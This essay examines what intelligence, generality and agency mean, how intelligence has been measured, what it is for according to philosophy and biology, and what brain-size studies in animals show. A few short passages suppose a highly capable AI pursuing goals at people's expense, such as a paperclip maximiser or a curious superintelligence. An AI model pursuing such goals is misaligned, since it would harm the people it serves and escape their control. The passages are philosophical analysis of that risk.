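# Why Build Highly Capable General Agents, and What Greater Intelligence Is For

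## What intelligence, generality and agency mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities range across many fields, as a person's do. Most definitions use human ability as the standard, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the term in industry or academia and disputes that human intelligence is general at all. A system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field is called a superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces that idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who argued in 1965 that such a machine could design even better machines and would be the last invention people would need to make.

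Whether machines of this kind are worth building depends on what intelligence is for. It also depends on whether the benefits people expect from intelligence require a general agent, meaning one system that can pursue almost any goal by its own actions, and on whether general intelligence needs a body or brain-like hardware to be useful.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Greater intelligence would be valuable if it sped up the search for new medicines, but a collection of separate programs might supply it, with one predicting the shapes of proteins and another planning clinical trials. Someone may therefore value intelligence highly and still see no reason to build a general agent. Someone who does want a general agent may see no reason to give it a body, since a system that only reads and writes text can help a chemist.

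General AI agents already exist and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The practical question is therefore how much more capable to make them.

### Intelligence as achieving goals

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all concerned an individual dealing with an environment. Most implied a goal by referring to success or profit, and most stressed learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment beforehand. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

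They then turned the phrase into mathematics. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward stands in for the goal, much as a trainer uses food with a dog that cannot follow an explanation. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

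The overall score of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, understood as a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
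- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit;
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights can't be equal because the set of environments is infinite. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because chess is a fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

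In a toy example, only three environments exist, A, B and C. Their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B and C, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| | A | B | C | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
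| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

With the original weights, the generalist scores slightly higher. Moving 1/8 of weight from B to A puts the specialist ahead, although neither system has changed. The specialist leads whenever A carries more than 60 per cent of the total weight; A carried 57 per cent at the start and 71 per cent after the change. If the specialist's one skill had been in C, it would have scored only 0.125 with the original weights, which is roughly Deep Blue's situation.

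The full measure has the same weakness. Program length depends on which idealised computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor matter, since changing the computer alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten bits change it by a factor of about a thousand. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, the weights can be chosen so that the policy scores close to the maximum. They put most of the weight on an environment that never gives any reward again once the agent departs from that policy. With suitable weights, even an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Other weights give AIXI, the theoretical agent that is optimal under the original measure, a score close to zero. Leike and Hutter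 regard the computers behind these results as unnatural, but they knew of no successful criterion for a natural one.

Critics have also questioned the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly all of an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting simpler ones more heavily. The measure also has a practical problem, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a workable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

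These objections don't refute the informal definition, but they show that mathematics alone cannot establish that a generalist is more intelligent than a specialist, let alone more useful. The ranking depends on which tasks count and how much weight each gets, and people have to decide that on other grounds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar conclusion through philosophy. They accept that general intelligence is the ability to reach many goals in many environments, but they deny that it can be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices, because for every scoring model there will be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result.

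We can still talk about intelligence without a precise scale. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses the word to mean the capacity to predict and steer the world. Humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, and that difference is real whether or not anyone can define it. This meaning is enough for many purposes, but it helps little in comparing two systems with different strengths.

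Legg and Hutter's definition places no limit on an agent's senses, hardware or internal workings. They answer the objection that a machine might perform well without understanding anything by saying that understanding concerns them only so far as it affects performance. On this view, a body is necessary only if a system without one does worse at the tasks in question, which experiments can test.

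### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objects to any definition that rests on performance alone. Developers can buy skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data, and the result need not be able to cope with anything new. For Chollet, skill is what intelligence produces. Intelligence itself is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out the technicalities, each task contributes

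$$\text{expected value of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

multiplied by the value that people place on the task, and the score is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information that it takes in during training. If two systems start out alike, with priors of 0.1, and reach the same skill, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.4, then the quicker learner scores two and a half times as high, other things being equal.

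Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution needed in the test departs from the simplest one that fits the training data. Chollet gives an example with two training points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it fails when the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one is longer, but it labels −0.1 correctly and handles unexpected cases better.

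Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all minds on one absolute scale. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that any two methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, although he grants that the problems of our universe are a special selection. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. That is correct, but it means their measure depends on the choice of weights. Chollet makes this choice openly by limiting the range to tasks that matter to humans and using human learners as the standard of comparison.

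*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. Chollet's definition can be so narrow that its benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, measures a talent for such puzzles rather than general intelligence. Which definition is more useful for judging the value of AI depends on the work. A hospital that wants scans read accurately has little reason to care how many scans the system needed in training, but a laboratory facing a new disease has few examples to offer and needs a system that learns efficiently. General intelligence can be defined to cover both cases, as the ability to achieve goals, or learn to achieve them, across a wide range of tasks and settings.

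### Capability, generality and autonomy

Talk of "more advanced" AI tends to run together how well a system performs, how many kinds of task it can handle, and how much it does without human direction. Existing systems show that these properties come apart:

- AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go and could do nothing else. It had capability without generality.
- ChatGPT-3.5, in its plain chat form, could respond on almost any subject, but it waited for a user's message and returned only text. It had generality without much autonomy.
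- A Waymo driverless car steers itself through traffic, and driving is all it does. It has autonomy without generality.
- Claude 3.5 gained the power to move a cursor and click when developers connected it to suitable software. Its autonomy could rise while the underlying model stayed the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use these four systems to illustrate a finer scheme for rating a system's autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings). Their autonomy scale has six levels, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level a system acts only as its user dictates, and at the highest it performs every task without oversight. They point out that autonomy saves human effort by reducing human control, and they do not regard the highest level as a desirable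 goal unless the system is contained, reliably aligned with human aims and limited in what it can do.

Generality is harder to measure. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a series of stages towards AGI. Its follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), classifies the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that this is needed because existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare machines with people.

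### Tools and agents

A tool answers or computes on request and leaves the choice of action to its user. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, observing, choosing an action, and reacting to the result. Both can use the same knowledge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial program that recommends trades with one that executes them, and a medical system that suggests a diagnosis to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices.

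Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy from 0 to 5. A system that works only through human intermediaries can still reach level 4 if its influence is comprehensive, which is the same level as a system with intermediate power over the physical world. The distinction between acting through people and acting physically therefore does not separate safe systems from dangerous ones.

The line is not sharp either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. They treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. Legg and Hutter's mathematics uses the word more broadly still, counting a program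 that only answers questions as an agent whose actions are its answers. A high score on their measure therefore does not imply that a system has the means to act in the world.

### Value as a means and value for its own sake

Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, as money is, and final value if it is good for its own sake, as happiness is usually said to be. Intelligence has instrumental value for whoever can use it, since it helps people cure diseases and build bridges. Some people also hold that understanding is good for its own sake.

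The distinction affects what counts as a reason to build a general agent. If intelligence is only a means, more of it is worth only what it brings about, and a narrow program that achieves the same result at the same cost and risk is just as good. If intelligence is valuable for its own sake, creating a new and greater mind might be worthwhile apart from anything it does for people. Neither view follows from the formal definitions. Legg and Hutter's score, for example, measures success at whatever goals the rewards define, including bad ones.

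Any final value may also belong to something other than intelligence itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence may matter morally only because it tends to accompany other things, such as sentience or membership in a moral community. That connection might not hold in AI systems, whose pattern of abilities is unlike that of any animal. A machine could then be extremely intelligent but lack what made intelligence seem valuable in humans.

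## Philosophical accounts of what intelligence is for

Whether a machine could lack what makes human intelligence valuable depends partly on what intelligence is for. Philosophers and scientists have given several answers, and some that seem to conflict are compatible. For example, an animal's intelligence could be information processing and also serve its survival, because the first describes how intelligence works and the second describes what it does for the animal.

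### How a thing works and what it is for

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, separated these questions with the example of a cash register. He described it at three levels:

- **What it does and why.** The register adds prices. Addition is the right operation because of how shopping works. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference to the bill, sorting them into two piles makes no difference either, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition obeys all these rules.
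- **How it represents and processes the information.** The register might use decimal or binary numerals, and it might add the digits from right to left and carry.
- **What carries out the process.** Gears would do, and so would transistors.

A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register in completely different material.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that explaining why a system computes what it does requires looking outside the mechanism, at its environment and the task there. Many readers of Marr neglect this question and attend only to what the system computes. One of the paper's examples is a brainstem circuit that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. It does this by integration, which adds up velocity over time to give distance. The wiring explains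 how the circuit integrates, but integration is the right operation, and multiplication would be useless, because of how a moving eye's velocity relates to its position.

"What is it for?" can also be a question about origins or about present use. A designer builds a cash register to produce correct bills. Natural selection has no aims, but it preserves organs because of their effects, so biologists say the heart's function is to pump blood. Neither kind of origin determines what a thing is good for now. Fingers did not evolve for playing the piano, for example, but that is still a good use of them. Several of the accounts below start from what intelligence evolved to do, so they need a further argument to establish what a machine's intelligence must be like or what it would be worth.

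### Information processing and prediction

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave a classic information-processing account of intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out, as a computer does when it runs a line of a program.

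Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They compared the hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and they accepted that evidence might prove it false.

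John Searle later objected that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, an argument that belongs with the question of brain-like hardware. The claim that intelligence requires a symbol system has a different problem. Today's language models are neural networks, which store what they have learned as billions of numerical weights rather than as expressions that the system can look up and rearrange. A defender can reply that these networks run on digital computers, which are symbol systems. But the symbols in that case only encode numbers for the computer to multiply, which explains almost nothing about how a network answers a question about chemistry. Newell and Simon were making a claim about the architecture of intelligence, at roughly Marr's middle level, which is more specific than the claim that a computer can run any intelligent process.

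Their account also leaves open what intelligence is for. They wrote that we measure a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" in a varied and difficult environment, but their definition of a symbol system doesn't specify those ends.

Later accounts base intelligence on prediction instead of the symbols Newell and Simon proposed. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), by Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, argues that intelligence is prediction in any material, from the first self-replicating molecules to current language models. In neuroscience, the theory of predictive processing holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising its beliefs or by acting to make the prediction come true. The theory is attractive because a single process would explain perception, learning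 and action.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Chen sees much merit in defining intelligence as prediction but thinks that prediction alone is not enough. If two people foresee rain equally well and only one takes an umbrella, a definition based on prediction alone has to count them as equally intelligent. It would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. Chen's definition requires more, because something can benefit from a prediction only if some outcomes are better for it than others.

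The "dark room" problem illustrates the same difficulty. If a creature's only aim were to reduce prediction error, it could find a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and stay there until it starved. The usual reply, given in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Animals have evolved an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar, so most would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. Lundh (2026) defends this reply in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook of the same name. Humans who enter a dark room turn on the light because that reduces their uncertainty about what is in it, whereas animals adapted to caves have different expectations and are comfortable in the dark.

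The reply explains why the creature leaves the room, but only by building its needs into its predictions. An expectation of being fed that no amount of hunger can weaken functions as a desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe a further problem, which they credit to the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to resist evidence, or a thirsty agent could remove the prediction error by ceasing to expect a drink. Yet if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction ought to change. A creature whose desires are separate from its predictions handles this easily, since it can keep its beliefs about water and stop wanting to drink the contaminated water.

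In newer versions of the theory, an agent scores each possible plan by how much it would reduce uncertainty and how well it would bring about preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues argue that those preferences amount to desires. If they are right, a theory that describes the mind only in terms of predictions cannot fully explain action. Prediction would then be a large part of how intelligence works, but it would not explain what intelligence is for.

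### An instrument for any goal

David Hume's theory of action centres on the separation between thinking and wanting. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason tells us what is true and what leads to what, but cannot move us by itself. Learning that a well is poisoned will stop me drinking from it only if I want to stay alive.

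Philosophers now often put the point in terms of fit. A belief that does not match the world should change, whereas a desire that does not match the world gives the person a motive to change the world. Junker and colleagues quote David Lewis on how independent the two are: "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) extended this independence to machines. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a system with a tiny memory could not hold a very complicated goal.

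To see why the thesis is plausible, we can imagine a planning program that takes a description of a desired state, predicts the effects of many possible actions, and picks the ones most likely to produce that state. Replacing "no one has malaria" with "there are as many paperclips as possible" changes one input, and the methods for predicting and searching can stay the same. The definition of general intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest also leaves the goals open, with information as the means of achieving them.

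Critics of Hume reply that some beliefs do motivate. On their view, a person who fully grasped why cruelty is wrong would have some motive to avoid it, and a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share at least our basic moral aims. They may be right about reason, if reason is taken to include moral insight. But their reply counts against Bostrom's thesis only if skill at planning also requires that insight. Many able planners in history have had terrible aims, and refusing to call such planners intelligent wouldn't make them less effective.

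Another limitation of the thesis is that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and aims are possible, not which are likely. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human judgements of their answers, so the same process that builds a model's abilities also shapes its aims. Those aims could be much closer to ours than aims chosen at random. The thesis still implies that we can't rely on intelligence alone to produce good aims.

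### Regulation of a living body

Some theorists hold that an animal's aims come from its need to stay alive, and that intelligence makes sense only as part of meeting that need.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living system as one that keeps producing its own parts. For example, the chemical reactions in a cell make the membrane that contains them. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production, and held that living is itself a process of cognition. On their view, sugar is food only for an organism that has to feed, and without such organisms the world would contain chemicals but nothing good or bad.

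The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the front of the brain. Some of them still did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about work, money and friends. One patient spent most of half an hour comparing two possible dates for an appointment and could not choose. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings, learned from earlier successes and failures, normally mark some options as good or bad before deliberation begins, and that without them a person can reason indefinitely without deciding.

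The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that a brain's most important job is to manage the body's resources. It forecasts the need for water, salt and glucose and tries to meet each need before it becomes urgent. Blood pressure, for example, has to rise as a person stands up, or the person may faint. In her view, thinking developed to help with this task.

From such ideas one might argue that a machine without needs cannot be intelligent:

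1. An intelligent system must rank some outcomes above others.
2. In living things, the ranking comes from the need to stay alive.
3. Therefore a system with no need to stay alive cannot be intelligent.

The conclusion follows only if nothing but survival can supply a ranking. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that intelligence needs motivation and that pure prediction supplies none, since it gives a model no basis for ranking one pattern above another. But they regard survival as one very difficult, long-lasting goal among others. It requires intelligence because the physical world is complicated and always changing, and another hard goal in a rich enough environment could too. People can supply the ranking through the rules of a game or through judgements of which answers are better. Go programs, for example, rank positions by the chance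 of winning, even though they have no metabolism to maintain.

The evidence from Damasio's patients supports this reply more than it supports the argument. The patients were alive and had the usual needs, but they seem to have lost the connection between values and the options in front of them. An engineer can build such a connection without building a body.

A defender of the life-regulation account can answer that the machine's goals come from its programmers. Nothing happens to the Go program if it loses, so winning matters to them and not to it. That may well be true, and it bears on whether a machine has interests of its own or deserves moral concern, but it has little bearing on how well the machine plays. If we define intelligence so that only a being with something at stake can have it, a machine could design drugs and run laboratories without being intelligent, and the definition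 would not help anyone decide whether to build one.

A more interesting version of the claim is that living things may be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions than a system with a reward written in advance, because they adjust what they seek as they become hungry, injured or safe. Experiments can test this prediction. It suggests how a machine's goals might need to work, but it doesn't imply that only a living thing could have such goals. Agüera y Arcas connects life and intelligence without relying on a body's needs. In an interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, he said that the two are closely coupled because both are computational.

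The life-regulation account implies that if a machine has no needs, people have to provide its goals, either deliberately or through the side effects of training.

### A social capacity

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes could solve laboratory problems that seemed far harder than any they faced in finding food. The gorillas he watched in Rwanda had plenty to eat close at hand and spent much of the day resting and playing. Humphrey suggested that their hardest problems were social. An animal in a group needs its companions but also competes with them, and every move it makes may change what they do next, as in chess. An animal that reads others better gains an advantage, which puts pressure on the others to improve.

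Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that one part of human intelligence, the conscious use of reasons, evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and judge others' attempts to persuade them. This would explain the well-known fault of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The habit is a poor way for a lone thinker to find the truth, but a good way to prepare one side of a debate.

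Their evidence includes a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which cards one must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Only about one person in ten gets it right alone, but in one experiment about three quarters of small groups did, after members argued for different answers.

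The theory explains why people reason better together, but it may go too far as an account of how reasoning originated. A hunter tracking wounded prey also benefits from careful reasoning, with no one to persuade. Orangutans pose a similar difficulty for Humphrey's proposal, since they solve hard problems even though adults live mostly alone. Comparing brains across species tests such proposals better than single examples can.

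Whatever its origin, human intelligence also relies on shared knowledge. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, stress that science and technology depend on "communities of knowledge", in which each person relies on a vast amount that others have worked out and written down. No individual could produce a modern telephone from scratch. Part of what we admire as human intelligence belongs to libraries, schools and research groups, so comparing one machine with one person can miss it.

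### An activity worth having for itself

Aristotle valued one kind of thinking, contemplation, for its own sake, whereas all the accounts so far allow thinking to be a burden. If intelligence is for solving problems, a creature with no problems left has no reason to think. In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that contemplation, the active understanding of the highest truths, is the best activity open to human beings. He said that we go to war for the sake of peace and do business for the sake of leisure, but contemplation has no further aim. It also requires less equipment and less help from others than political or military success.

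Aristotle supported his claim about contemplation with an argument about function. A good flautist plays the flute well, and a good human life likewise performs the characteristic human activity well, which for Aristotle is the use of reason. The argument is weakest where it moves from what is characteristic to what is good. Humans are also unusually good at deceiving one another, but that does not make lying well the best life. The claim about contemplation can still be defended without this argument, because many people would choose to understand the universe even if nothing practical came of it.

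Venkatesh Rao's *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017) defends a similar view. Rao observes that most definitions treat thought as a tool that one puts down when the job is finished. Rao proposes instead that intelligence is "the ability to think interesting thoughts", and that humans think mainly because they enjoy it. The enjoyment may have evolved because curious animals discovered useful things. But people can enjoy eating without thinking about nutrition, and they can likewise keep thinking long after it has served its original function, so the reason thinking evolved can differ from the reason people value it now.

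Rao also concludes that a superintelligence that thought for pleasure would want interesting company and would be a partner to humans, whereas one that collected paperclips would be a threat. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this, because curiosity is one more final goal that a system could pursue at our expense. Such a system might find people dull, or be interested in them the way a biologist is interested in mice.

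Aristotle believed that people who already know spend their time more pleasantly than those who are still inquiring. For Rao, by contrast, interest depends on novelty, which mathematics might never run out of. If a machine answered every open question tomorrow, Aristotle's philosopher would have more to contemplate, but Rao's curious thinker might have lost something.

### What more intelligence would be worth

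Defining intelligence as information processing or prediction does not by itself establish its value. A perfect forecast of rain has no value to a person who cannot act on it and does not care about the weather.

On the life-regulation account, intelligence can stop being valuable. Rao mentions the sea squirt, which uses its brain to find a rock, attaches itself, and then digests the brain. For an animal in a stable niche, the benefits of more intelligence may not justify the energy it uses. Human needs are harder to satisfy, so a machine that helped people avoid illness and hunger would have great value on this account. The machine would not need a body of its own, because its value would come from its effects on people's bodies.

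On the social account, some gains in intelligence cancel out, since two people trying to outwit each other may end up where they began if both become cleverer. But everyone can benefit at once from getting better at checking arguments and sharing knowledge. A machine that was better at persuading people than at finding their mistakes could make a group's reasoning worse.

If intelligence is an end in itself, more of it can be worth having even when it produces nothing, but the value lies in exercising it. Aristotle pointed out that a person can possess an excellent capacity while asleep. A highly capable machine adds this kind of value only if its processing amounts to contemplation or enjoyment, and current evidence does not settle whether any machine's does. People don't gain this value by having a machine think for them, just as paying someone to take a walk doesn't give the payer the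 pleasure of walking. They gain it if the machine gives them more to understand or more free time to think.

If intelligence is only an instrument, its worth depends on the goals it serves, and it can be negative. Suppose a more capable system raises its users' chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, whatever they are trying to do. Each success at a good aim produces 10 units of benefit, and each success at a bad one produces 20 units of harm. The improvement is worth having only if more than two thirds of the attempts have good aims. A further increase in capability would not change that threshold, but it would increase the net benefit above it and the net harm below it.

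## What intelligence has done for living things

Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, and their history is the only long record of how intelligence helps and harms its owner. We can use that record to test the common assumption that more intelligence always helps whoever has it. We can't use it to judge what a machine would be worth to people, because natural selection favors only survival and reproduction.

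Most of the evidence concerns brain size, because researchers can't test the intelligence of hundreds of wild species. Large animals need large brains to run their bodies, so biologists compare each brain with the size expected for an animal of that weight. This relative brain size is a rough stand-in for intelligence, because it ignores the number of neurons and the connections between them. But *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which mammals with relatively larger brains solved problems better.

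### When a large brain is worth its cost

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment. According to this view, called the environmental complexity thesis, thinking benefits an animal only where conditions vary in ways that matter to it and that it can detect.

In a toy example, an animal gets 10 units of food when its behaviour suits the season, wet or dry, and nothing when it doesn't. A rigid animal always behaves as if the season were wet. A flexible one follows a cue such as humidity, but has to spend 1.5 units on a larger brain. Their average gains are:

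| Share of seasons that are wet | Rigid | Flexible, cue right 90% of the time | Flexible, cue right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The flexible animal does better when both seasons are common and the cue is reliable. If nearly every season is wet, a fixed habit is right almost every time and uses no extra energy. If the cue is poor, the flexible animal spends energy on a brain that is often wrong.

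Other animals are one source of complexity. Nicholas Humphrey proposed that apes need their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another, and in the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed this idea into the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar found that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Alex DeCasien and colleagues later compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Diet and social life may both have mattered, since finding ripe fruit and keeping track of allies each require an animal to follow a changing situation.

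The energy a brain uses is easier to measure. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, or ten times the body's average per gram. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which says that our ancestors could meet this demand because a richer diet let them manage with a smaller gut, another organ that uses a lot of energy. Later evidence is mixed. A comparison of 100 mammal species by Ana Navarrete and colleagues found no general tendency for species with larger brains to have smaller guts, although guppies bred for large brains did develop smaller guts.

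### Brain size and survival in the wild

Large brains use so much energy that they should bring some benefit. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the benefit is flexible behaviour, which helps an animal survive dangers that its instincts don't cover. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, using death rates from 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. They found that adults of species with relatively larger brains were less likely to die in a given year. The Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) gives extreme examples. Between 6 and 12 per cent of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35 per cent of willow ptarmigan and 50 per cent of spruce grouse, which weigh about the same but have much smaller brains.

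Cockatoos and grouse differ in many other ways, so these examples prove little by themselves. The full analysis allowed for differences between regions and bird families and, according to the University of Bath's release of the same title, for migration, competition for mates and the behaviour of chicks. But the researchers cautioned that they had no clear proof that the birds survive by changing their behaviour.

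Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, come closer to showing how a brain might save a bird's life. They examined 3,521 birds that people had brought to a taxidermist. Those killed by traffic had relatively smaller brains than the rest but normal-sized hearts, livers and lungs, which is evidence against poor condition as the explanation. The benefit also seems to depend on the level of danger. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* reports that, among 486 small birds in Finland, those with larger heads were more likely to escape pygmy owls, but only when the risk of attack was high.

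In mammals, a larger brain may help individuals but still put the species at risk. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, studied 474 species using path analysis, a method that tests which of several proposed causal diagrams fit the data. Species with larger brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with a worse rating on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. Once the analysis took these traits into account, brain size made no difference, except among primates, where larger brains were still associated with greater risk.

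The trouble seems to be slow reproduction. A species whose mothers each raise one infant every few years can't replace its adults as fast as hunters kill them, however clever the species is. Large brains do not seem to endanger birds in the same way, perhaps because fathers and other helpers also feed the chicks. Even primates get some compensation, as *Slowly but Surely* finds that the young of larger-brained primates are more likely to survive, although they take longer to grow up.

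### Breeding animals to learn better

Comparisons between species can't fully separate the effects of a brain from everything else that goes with it. Breeding experiments do better, because researchers choose which animals reproduce.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki offered fruit flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay their eggs on, one laced with bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both flavours without the quinine. They bred the next generation from eggs laid then on the flavour that had never been bitter, which favoured flies that remembered. After about 15 generations the flies had become much better at avoiding the flavour that had been bitter, and also learned better with new flavours. But their larvae did worse than ordinary larvae when food was scarce. *The quick are the dead*, which summarises several such experiments, adds that flies bred for learning had shorter lives.

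*A larger brain confers a benefit* describes how Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. Because they could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, they let each pair breed first. They then continued the large-brained lines with the offspring of the top fifth of parents and the small-brained lines with the offspring of the bottom fifth. After two generations, the lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size.

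Large-brained females did better on a test that involved telling numbers apart, and they survived better when the researchers housed them with predators. Larger brains did not improve survival in males. The large-brained lines also had 19 per cent fewer offspring. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test showed that larger brains cause better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that conclusion in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013).

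The drawbacks of learning are not always so large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning, which lived as long and laid as many eggs as ordinary wasps. Their learning advantage faded when the selection stopped, which suggests a small drawback that did not show up in the other measurements. But *The quick are the dead* reports that among pheasants released into the wild, the birds that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer.

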